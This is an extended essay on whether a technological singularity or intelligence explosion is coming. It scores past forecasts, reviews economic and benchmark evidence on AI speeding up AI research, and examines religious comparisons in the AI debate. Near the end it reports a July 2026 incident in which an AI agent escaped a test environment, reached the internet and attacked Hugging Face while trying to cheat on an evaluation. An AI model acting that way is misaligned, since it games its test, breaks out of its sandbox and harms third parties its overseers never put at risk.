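In 2008, Steven Pinker said there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars as futures that never came, and added that processing power is not "a pixie dust" that solves every problem. He gave no date and didn't say that a singularity would never happen, so he made no forecast that could fail. But his claim that there was no reason to believe in one was too strong even in 2008, because people had already set out an argument for it with steps that others could examine. Processing power has also mattered more than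 his joke suggests. AI companies made much of their progress by using far more of it, along with more data and better training methods.

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that the Singularity needs software as well as fast computers, and that nobody could write the software without first understanding human cognition. They expected progress to slow as scientists learned more about the brain and found more special cases to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They concluded that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

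Shermer thought that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. He pointed out that scientists had mapped the whole nervous system of a roundworm and still had no idea how it "thinks". That forecast remains open, but the reasoning behind it, that engineers must understand a brain before they can build something that does its work, has fared badly. Machines now write programs and hold conversations, even though the roundworm is still largely a mystery. Shermer ended by predicting that "we are 10 years away … and always will be." He was joking about people who keep moving their dates, but no particular day could ever confirm this as a forecast.

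Other critics made predictions only about their own lifetimes. In *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), the physicist Steve Hsu was confident that the Singularity wouldn't come in his lifetime, and doubted that a machine would pass even "a strong version of the Turing test", which he didn't define. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might have superintelligent AI in a century, but thought it less likely than his peers did, a prediction that would be hard to prove wrong.

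| Critic | Claim | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, 2008 | No reason to expect a Singularity | Not a dated forecast |
| Hsu, 2008 | Not in his lifetime | Open |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Still wondering in 2100 | Open |
| Shermer, 2012 | Human-level AI is centuries away | Open |
| Naam, about 2014 | AI is not becoming more general | Failed |

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, wrote in *Popular Science* that the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* couldn't play chess or drive a car, and that researchers were "just building better and better specialized systems". This was a fair description of the field in 2014, but it was wrong about the trend, since a single language model can now translate, write software and explain a photograph. Neither Naam's mistake nor Minsky's shows whether the Singularity will happen, or when.

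### Forecasts with numbers attached

The critics in the table mostly limited their risk by choosing distant dates. Forecasters who made cautious predictions about particular test scores took a bigger risk. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022, and the best system got 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on other questions, gave it 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. The Brier scores are 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, about as bad as Simon's. A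 single question is a poor guide to anyone's forecasting ability, but critics who quote Simon and Minsky should quote these forecasts too.

Longer-range numerical forecasts are harder to score but easier to revise honestly. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*. Two years later she moved her own 50% date to about 2040. Yudkowsky rejected her method and expected AI sooner. He has given few numbers, but he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds in a bet on whether AI will have destroyed the world by the start of 2030.

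The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts a similar question in April and May 2026. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" reports a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

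Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from anyone who enters them, gives earlier dates. In late July 2026, its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The four-year gap comes entirely from different definitions of "general", which is a good reason not to treat Metaculus's dates and the panel's as forecasts of the same thing.

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the work of improving AI during 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantities they could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the 32 months from publication to the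 end of 2027 would become about 49, moving the scenario's ending to the spring of 2029. They graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but unlike him they reported a disappointing result within a year.

### After a miss

When Kokotajlo started work on the scenario, his median forecast for AGI was 2027. He had moved it to 2028 by the time the scenario came out and to around 2030 by late 2025, then brought it forward again in April 2026. Revising in both directions is what one would expect from someone following the evidence. Goertzel's second title is less reassuring, because he kept the 2016 date and added another "really", which meant a missed date could be blamed on people not trying hard enough.

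In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) kept his dates of 2005 to 2030 but changed what had to happen. He described the Singularity as the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so a war that stopped it would no longer count against him. He also added a route he had not listed in 1993, Digital Gaia, in which tiny networked sensors and processors spread through everyday objects. He considered the number of routes one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity would happen, but it also gives a generous judge more ways to say that it did. If people accept the executives' announcements of 2026, his prediction came true four years before the 2030 deadline, but it has not come true by his own definition, which requires greater-than-human intelligence and a runaway.

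Critics have also changed their criteria. In the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed a Turing test for consciousness in which a machine must concisely describe what is happening in a picture and how the objects relate to each other. They said that no program came close, and called image understanding one of AI's great unsolved problems. Ordinary chatbots now do this for holiday photographs, but hardly anyone concludes that they are conscious. Koch and Tononi later argued that a digital computer could behave just like a person while experiencing next to nothing. Their theory of consciousness supports that view, so the change may well be an improvement, but passing their original test no longer counts as evidence of consciousness. Many people similarly lost interest in automatic programming once machines could do Bringsjord's classroom problems.

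Several open predictions come due close together. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor ends with 2029, Yudkowsky's with Caplan ends on the first day of 2030, and the period Vinge gave for the singularity ends later that year. Both bets specify what counts as losing. Vinge's prediction is harder to judge because he said only that he would be surprised if the singularity came outside that period, and he died in 2024.

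## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

The bets that end around 2030 will settle whether machines have reached particular abilities. They won't settle whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because that depends on how the machines got there. Good's mechanism requires AI to speed up the research that improves AI. People often treat three different developments as signs of this:

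- AI systems become more capable;
- AI does a larger share of the research on its successors;
- that research goes faster because AI is doing it.

A company can improve its models for years by buying more computers while people do all the research. It can also hand most of its programming to AI and finish no sooner, if its researchers were mostly waiting for experiments to run. If its research does speed up, hiring more people may be the reason. A speed-up caused by AI is harder to measure than model improvement or the automation of programming, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have moved without AI.

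### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for the Singularity in national statistics. He set the threshold for its arrival at economic growth above 20% a year, fast enough to double an economy in less than four years.

In Nordhaus's model, computers and software ("information capital") improve quickly while the supply of labour barely grows. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace labour with capital. If it is below one, labour remains the bottleneck and growth slows towards stagnation, but if it is above one, capital takes a growing share of income and growth accelerates. In an example with a fixed labour force, capital that became 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeded the range of Nordhaus's chart after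 about 70 years.

He then listed what the statistics should show if an economy were on this path, and checked American data up to about 2015.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution is above one | Ambiguous, too close to one to tell |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
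| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Gains that the statistics miss show up in other industries | No |

In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20% roughly when capital receives 80% of all income. Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year and would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

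In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant who takes the Singularity seriously agreed that slow productivity growth counted against an early singularity. Based only on economic arguments like this, the participant would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%. The discussion also includes a complaint that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data.

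A more basic limitation is that Nordhaus's model doesn't include research. Robin Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, noted that the model's growth accelerates even though its rate of innovation stays constant. Nordhaus assumed the 10% annual improvement. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) replaces that assumption with a feedback loop, in which a growing economy accumulates data and the data make its machines more productive. Accumulating only data or only capital produces limited growth, but accumulating both can push output towards infinity in a finite time. Nordhaus's negative results are therefore evidence against rapid automation of the whole economy up to 2015, but they bear only indirectly on Good's argument.

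### The same tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of Nordhaus's six tests every month. The lab dropped two others because they were too hard to measure regularly, and dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio might rise at first if machines accumulate before they raise output much, but in a fully automated economy each machine should eventually produce more, which would lower it. So Nordhaus's result for this ratio, which he counted against the singularity, may not have been evidence against it.

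The lab added other measures, including interest rates, electricity generation and the share of a product's price that goes to capital across its supply chain. To score each measure, the lab estimates how far it would normally drift from its 2010 level, then checks where the latest figures fall in that range. Figures in the top 5% count as strong evidence of a transformation, those in the next 15% as mild evidence, and those in the bottom 20% as evidence against it.

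On 1 July 2026, two of the twelve measures showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". If nothing unusual were happening and the measures were unrelated, chance would produce about 0.6 strong results and 1.8 mild ones, fewer than the lab found. But the measures overlap, and both strong results, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, continue trends that are older than today's AI. Because the rule compares them with 2010, a trend that has only continued can count as strong evidence.

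Output growth, labour productivity and total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain) were neutral. Only interest rates had changed category since the June edition, from neutral to mild. Rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, but they also rise for ordinary reasons, such as heavy government borrowing. In the June edition, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab quoted its economist Phil Trammell, who saw little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

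The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had sounded more confident in February. He believed that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025, according to Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, puts that growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. It also cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman's estimate that spending on data centres and related capital produced about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This spending goes towards building AI, so it doesn't show how much companies benefit from using it.

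Even a real jump in productivity might not come from AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus hours after a downturn, even without new technology. Brynjolfsson may turn out to be right, but five months later labour productivity showed no break under his own lab's rule.

All of these measures would lag behind an intelligence explosion, which could run for some time inside a few companies before it changed national income. An earlier sign would have to come from the AI systems or the people building them.

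### Machines are getting more capable

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of rising capability. The main figure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the 50% horizon, the length of task that a system should complete half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

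In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models with a new set of tasks. It left out the rest, for example because they were no longer available or had been far from the frontier when released. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, had one of more than five hours. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 89 days, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, and at the slower rate less than fourfold. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

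By May the measure had almost stopped working. METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considered anything above that unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on which the model often fails. If the model completes nearly every task, that length lies beyond the data, and small changes in the method can change the estimate a lot. The chart therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in 2026.

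The Epoch Capabilities Index can still track progress because it combines many tests on one scale, and Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch found that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year. A later update, with data to September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress has therefore been fast for two years but has not clearly sped up during that time.

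The timing makes it harder to credit the speed-up to AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company adopted before February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. The index sped up before AI was doing much of the programming, and did not obviously speed up again when AI took over most of it. Ideas may have been getting harder to find, so that progress would have slowed without AI's help. The index can't distinguish an unaided pace of 15 points a year from a pace of 10 that AI has raised to 15.

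Choosing a statistical test in advance does not remove this problem. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes such a test, based on the growth condition that Ord sets out. Researchers would plot the speed of improvement against capability, both on logarithmic scales, and estimate the slope over a moving time window. They would call growth explosive only if the slope exceeded 1 by more than the margin of error.

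Suppose someone applied this method to the Epoch index while it rose by a steady 15 points a year. If capability is the index itself, it grows at a constant speed, so the slope is 0 and the growth is not explosive. If each point instead multiplies capability by a fixed amount, the slope is exactly 1, the borderline for explosive growth. The slope therefore depends on how index points are converted into capability. Even a slope above 1 would not show that AI was responsible, because it could also occur if companies hired and spent faster every year.

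### AI is doing more of the research

The AI companies have the best evidence about how much of their research AI does, and they decide what to publish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects much of this evidence. Anthropic published further figures in two 2026 posts, *When AI builds itself* in June and another in September on measuring the pace of AI development.

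| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's adopted code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Lines of code adopted per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
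| Speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude | About fourfold in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding AI | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

These figures are good evidence that AI is doing more of the work, but much weaker evidence that the work is going faster. Lines of code can increase eightfold without an eightfold increase in progress, since AI may write longer programs or make it easy to try things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The share behind OpenAI's 100-fold rise must have started very low, at 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%.

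The 26% figure, which covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, needs particular care because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much each piece of work depended on Claude. Anthropic disclosed this, but outsiders can't repeat the rating. An AI model may also give AI too much credit for leading a project, just as people may overrate their own part in it. A panel of outside researchers could estimate the error by rating a random sample of the same projects.

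People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work have been unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers did real tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about such estimates. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. The two groups may do different work or have different access to the best models.

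Results on tests of research ability are uneven too. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems. Because optimization is easier to check automatically than the choice of which question to study, success at it is weak evidence that a model can choose questions well.

In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress attributable to AI. This is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than anything in the table, because it concerns the speed of research rather than who does it. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, such as AI making the company's research 50% faster.

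### How strong the feedback loop has to be

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, including Trammell, try to work out how much AI would have to help with AI research before progress could keep accelerating on its own. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies hire no more people and buy no more computers for training. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, so the condition they test is much easier to meet.

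Their model follows one loop, in which better algorithms let a company get more capability from the same computers, and the more capable AI then does more research that improves the algorithms further. They measure algorithms by the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. By one such measure, researchers in 2026 could match GPT-2, a 2019 model, with about one seven-hundredth of the original computing.

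The loop sustains an acceleration if

$$r \times s \times m > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve in the long run for a given increase in research effort. The parameter $s$ is how much a rise in AI capability adds to research effort, and $m$ is how much an improvement in algorithms adds to capability. The condition is equivalent to Ord's exponent $k$ being above 1, but it splits the exponent into parts that researchers can try to measure.

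Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1, because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort had also tripled. For $m$ they use 6.5, which comes from comparing the computing used to train models with their scores on the Epoch index. In practice this means that algorithms twice as efficient add about 4.5 points. That leaves

$$s > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

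so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough to keep up the previous pace as ideas get harder to find. Anything more would make progress accelerate.

They had almost no direct evidence about $s$, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort nearly twelvefold.

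The comparison is loose, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview while the 16 points refer to a different model. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, it would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because engineers are only one input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. At that share, making researchers four times as productive would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or roughly 3% for each of the 16 points.

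The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely, and the choice of estimate greatly changes the result. The next table varies only this estimate and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Needed per index point | Needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% | 12-fold |
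| 3.5-fold | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 7% | 3.2-fold |

With the highest estimate, a fourfold rise in total research effort would pass the threshold, but a 1.6-fold rise would not. So their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining holds under that estimate only if speeding up engineers does not speed up research by the same amount. That assumption seems right, since much of a laboratory's budget goes on experiments. But because the conclusion depends on it, the conclusion is less secure than it appears from the gap between 9% and 15%.

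A second calculation from their model gives a similar answer. In the model, $s$ should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that reflects how easily better AI can substitute for more AI. Estimates from 2023 put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, so a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI for $s$ to reach 0.15. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the share is changing quickly.

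Their 9% is also an average over more than a year. They think the return is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the gain came in the last few points, the current return is above 9%. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Why an acceleration might stop

Progress could pass the threshold and later stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of research more than others. A spurt ends when the parts AI can't improve hold up the rest, which is Thorstad's point about the slowest part of a process. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its speed.

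Computers could also be the bottleneck. Some of the best algorithms help only in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until a company bought more computers, however many ideas its researchers produced. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because companies kept buying more computers and had no reason to look for others. If the supply of computers stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that don't need larger training runs, and find some.

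An acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving programs that a computer can grade but make little difference to work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It could bring solutions to famous mathematical problems but only slow progress in messier fields. The Stanford measures might then stay neutral while the loop inside the laboratories passed its threshold, and critics who looked only at the economy would miss the acceleration.

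Someone who saw only the rising scores could also easily make the opposite mistake, and credit Good's feedback loop for progress that came from a different one. Capable AI earns money, companies spend the money on more computers, and the computers make the next AI more capable. This loop could speed up progress without AI doing any research. Revenue at the leading companies has roughly tripled each year, although investors still pay for most of their spending.

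### Amodei and Naam

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ramez Naam, who had doubted in *Popular Science* that AI was becoming more general, published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* the same month. He interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

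They may both be right, because people use "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Cunningham and colleagues list several meanings. In the loosest, a technology contributes to its own improvement, as computers have done for decades. In a stricter one, that contribution makes progress accelerate. In the strictest, the technology has fully automated its own improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used the strictest meaning in Anthropic's June post, and by that standard a company whose AI leads 26% of its research under supervision has not achieved recursive self-improvement.

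Amodei's claim is well supported if it means that AI now does a substantial part of AI research, but the evidence that this is accelerating the research is much weaker. His own company did not find a sustained doubling, which counts against the stronger versions of the acceleration claim. His motives are unclear, because he has a company to promote but was also arguing that the industry should slow down.

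Naam asked the more relevant question, but flat results on one company's tasks aren't enough to answer it. They suggest that AI is not steadily taking over that kind of research, though it may still be speeding up people who do the hardest parts themselves.

According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, a September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers mentions tentative extrapolations of the trend in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Projects that long are far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, so nobody can currently check whether the trend is on course.

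### Results that would count against each side

Suppose Anthropic reported in 2027 that Claude led 80% of its research, while the Epoch index was still rising by 15 points a year and the company was spending more than ever. That would be evidence against an intelligence explosion happening soon, since AI would be leading most of the research without speeding it up. Proponents could still say that progress would have collapsed without AI, but they would need evidence, such as a similar company that used less AI and fell behind.

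If progress kept speeding up while the number of researchers and computers stayed the same, that would count against the critics' view. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical paper, comes close to naming such a test. It cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, whereas people who expect AI to transform the world should expect it to double. The estimate dates from 2020, before AI did much research, so it can't show that AI has failed to help. But research productivity can be measured again, and critics who rely on its decline should take a reversal seriously.

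Economists have been the clearest in advance about what would count as evidence. Nordhaus set a threshold of 20% growth, the Stanford lab published its scoring rule, including what counts as evidence against a transformation, and Cunningham and colleagues gave a number that a company could check against its own records. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. Those forecasts concern acceleration itself, so they are a better test of this dispute than forecasts of AGI. Amodei's phrase and the announcements by Musk and Altman include no comparable threshold.

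The companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly gave some research teams a more capable model than others and compared their progress. An easier option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but would help show whether computing is the bottleneck.

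Politics could interrupt AI development before anyone can tell whether AI is speeding up AI research. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the supply of computers stopped growing and progress slowed, proponents could say that the intelligence explosion never had a fair chance, and critics could say that progress had always depended on buying more computers. The condition in Cunningham's model would help to decide between them, because it concerns how much AI can contribute to its own improvement when the supply of computers is fixed.

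## How companies, campaigners and critics use the religious comparison

Scholars compared the Singularity with apocalyptic belief to understand it, but in public arguments about AI, people mostly make the comparison to discredit someone. The targets now include companies that build AI, people who warn about it, and at least one company head who tried to limit how the military could use it.

### Aimed at the companies

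In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil before hundreds of believers at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he was the "token skeptic". At the time he thought the movement was a harmless joke. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) writes that it now scares him because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. He says the technology is changing the culture, and several of the world's richest men, who are "into some version of the Singularity now", have grown close to a president who has cut AI regulation. Horgan wants readers to expose the movement instead of smirking at it, so that taxpayers don't end up paying for its fantasies.

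Horgan relies heavily on *More Everything Forever*, a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker. In one of Becker's examples, Altman was asked about climate change and answered that the problem would be fairly easy for a powerful superintelligence. Horgan objects that the data centres needed to build it are making climate change worse.

This is evidence about what powerful people want and how it harms everyone else. Horgan offers less on the forecast itself. He writes that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008, which is doubtful for cancer, because immunotherapy now keeps some people with advanced melanoma alive for years. Slow medical progress would in any case be little guide to the speed of AI research. He also admits that ChatGPT surprised him. The surprise made him more afraid of the believers, but he doesn't ask whether they had foreseen something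 he had missed.

Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a French company that competes with the American laboratories. Fortune (2024) repeats what he told *The New York Times*: "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God." He added that he didn't believe in AGI because he was a strong atheist. This argument fails, since an atheist can still think engineers will build a machine with godlike abilities. But it is an effective remark about rivals because it makes their ambition look foolish and his own company's more modest products look sensible. Mensch has also dismissed warnings about AI, saying in 2026 that talk of extreme risks was often a distraction tactic, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*.

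Other critics concentrate on money. SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster, says developers deliberately play on associations with the divine because anyone who claims to be building something as powerful as God will easily find investors. *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, an essay in the German newspaper taz, argues that prophecies of doom are also mostly marketing for the product's supposed power. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up.

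It is hard to see what a company head could say to disprove the marketing theory. Promises and threats both count as evidence for it, and a modest statement presumably would too, as a way of seeming trustworthy. taz does cite outside evidence, a 2025 MIT study in which 95% of the companies surveyed had made no extra profit from generative AI. The study is a good reason to distrust the sales pitch, but it covers what customers earned in the product's early years, which is little evidence of what the systems will be able to do.

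The essayist Sam Kahn applies the religious comparison to Elon Musk's prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036." Kahn first took this seriously as economics, then decided it was a religious vision from a man with things to sell, in the tradition of preachers who announce the millennium and ask for a tithe. He may be right about the salesmanship. But Musk named an event and a year, so anyone can check in 2036 whether people still need money. Treating the prediction as a sermon excuses Musk from that test, because people don't check whether sermons come true.

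Some of the people who make the comparison are religious, and they mean something different by it. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg describes Christian groups that have grown up around the technology industry. James Kelly, who founded one called FaithTech with branches in 50 cities, says the typical gospel of Silicon Valley is that people can build their own way to salvation. Horgan calls the Singularity a cult to say that its followers lack good grounds for believing in it, while Kelly objects only to what they put their faith in. Paul Taylor, a former Oracle manager who became a pastor, complains that everyone is too frightened of a dragon that might destroy the world to deal with injustices that technology is already causing.

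In early 2026 the comparison came up in a dispute over military policy. Amodei wanted to stop the American armed forces from using Anthropic's technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, accused him of having a "God complex", Dnes.bg reports. Critics also accuse AI executives of playing God by building the technology, but Michael was objecting to Amodei's attempt to restrict its use.

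### Aimed at people who warn of danger

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the religious comparison against people who fear AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote the essay to head off regulation, and told an interviewer he did so because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

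He begins with a distinction from the history of Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and "bootleggers" wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. He argues that the bootleggers in AI are company heads who want rules that would keep out new competitors. He then says that attacking people's motives isn't enough and promises to consider their arguments on the merits.

He argues briefly on the merits that a machine isn't alive, so it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can. He then returns to motives. He says that "AI risk" has become a cult, and he copies out Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with his opponents' views inserted in brackets. He adds "the arrival of AI" where the definition mentions a coming transformation of society, and "AI bans" where it mentions a new, purified world.

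The second insertion fits poorly, since a ban on AI would leave the world much as it was. The first also fits Andreessen. He expects AI to give every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", and if machines ever replaced all human labour, he would expect "a material utopia". *The religion of techno-optimism*, by a critic of the industry in Disconnect, turns the charge back on Andreessen, accusing him of distracting people from present harms with promises of "eventual salvation".

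Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, agrees with Andreessen's conclusion because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. But he thinks Andreessen never addressed whether AI will kill us all, and writes that shouting that people are in a cult doesn't answer that question.

Andreessen usefully asks his opponents what would falsify their view and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. An incident in July 2026 provides a partial answer. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the episode and quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who plays it down, saying that the models were still pursuing a task that people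 had set and that OpenAI could shut them down.

Jackson's points count against the idea that AI had acquired purposes of its own. They do little to support Andreessen's argument that AI poses no danger because it is neither alive nor malicious. Years earlier, Eden had complained that critics of the Singularity keep attacking film plots, while serious writers worry about machines that are indifferent to people. A program that attacks a company for the sake of a test score fits that worry, and it doesn't have to be alive or hate anyone to do so. The episode is modest evidence for the view of people who predicted such things, and it is the kind of evidence Andreessen had asked for.

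The investor Peter Thiel goes further and uses theology itself. In autumn 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, hosted by the Acts 17 Collective, a non-profit for Christians in technology. In recordings obtained by *The Washington Post*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a luddite who wants to stop all science, and offered Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

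Andreessen complains that his opponents resemble believers. Thiel is a believer himself and gives his opponents a role in Christian prophecy. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist wins people over by seeming to offer safety, so in Thiel's scheme a more convincing warning about AI makes its author look more suspicious. If Yudkowsky found excellent new evidence of danger, it would only confirm the role Thiel has given him.

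### Two company heads choose their words

Dario Amodei has tried to keep religious language out of discussions of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on the good that AI might do, warns against treating the benefits as a prophecy of salvation. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) applies the same rule to the risks. In it, he tells people to avoid "doomerism", which for him includes thinking about risk "in a quasi-religious way". He writes that some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024, talking like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He wants limited regulation now, with stronger rules if stronger evidence emerges, and he thinks such voices made that harder to get.

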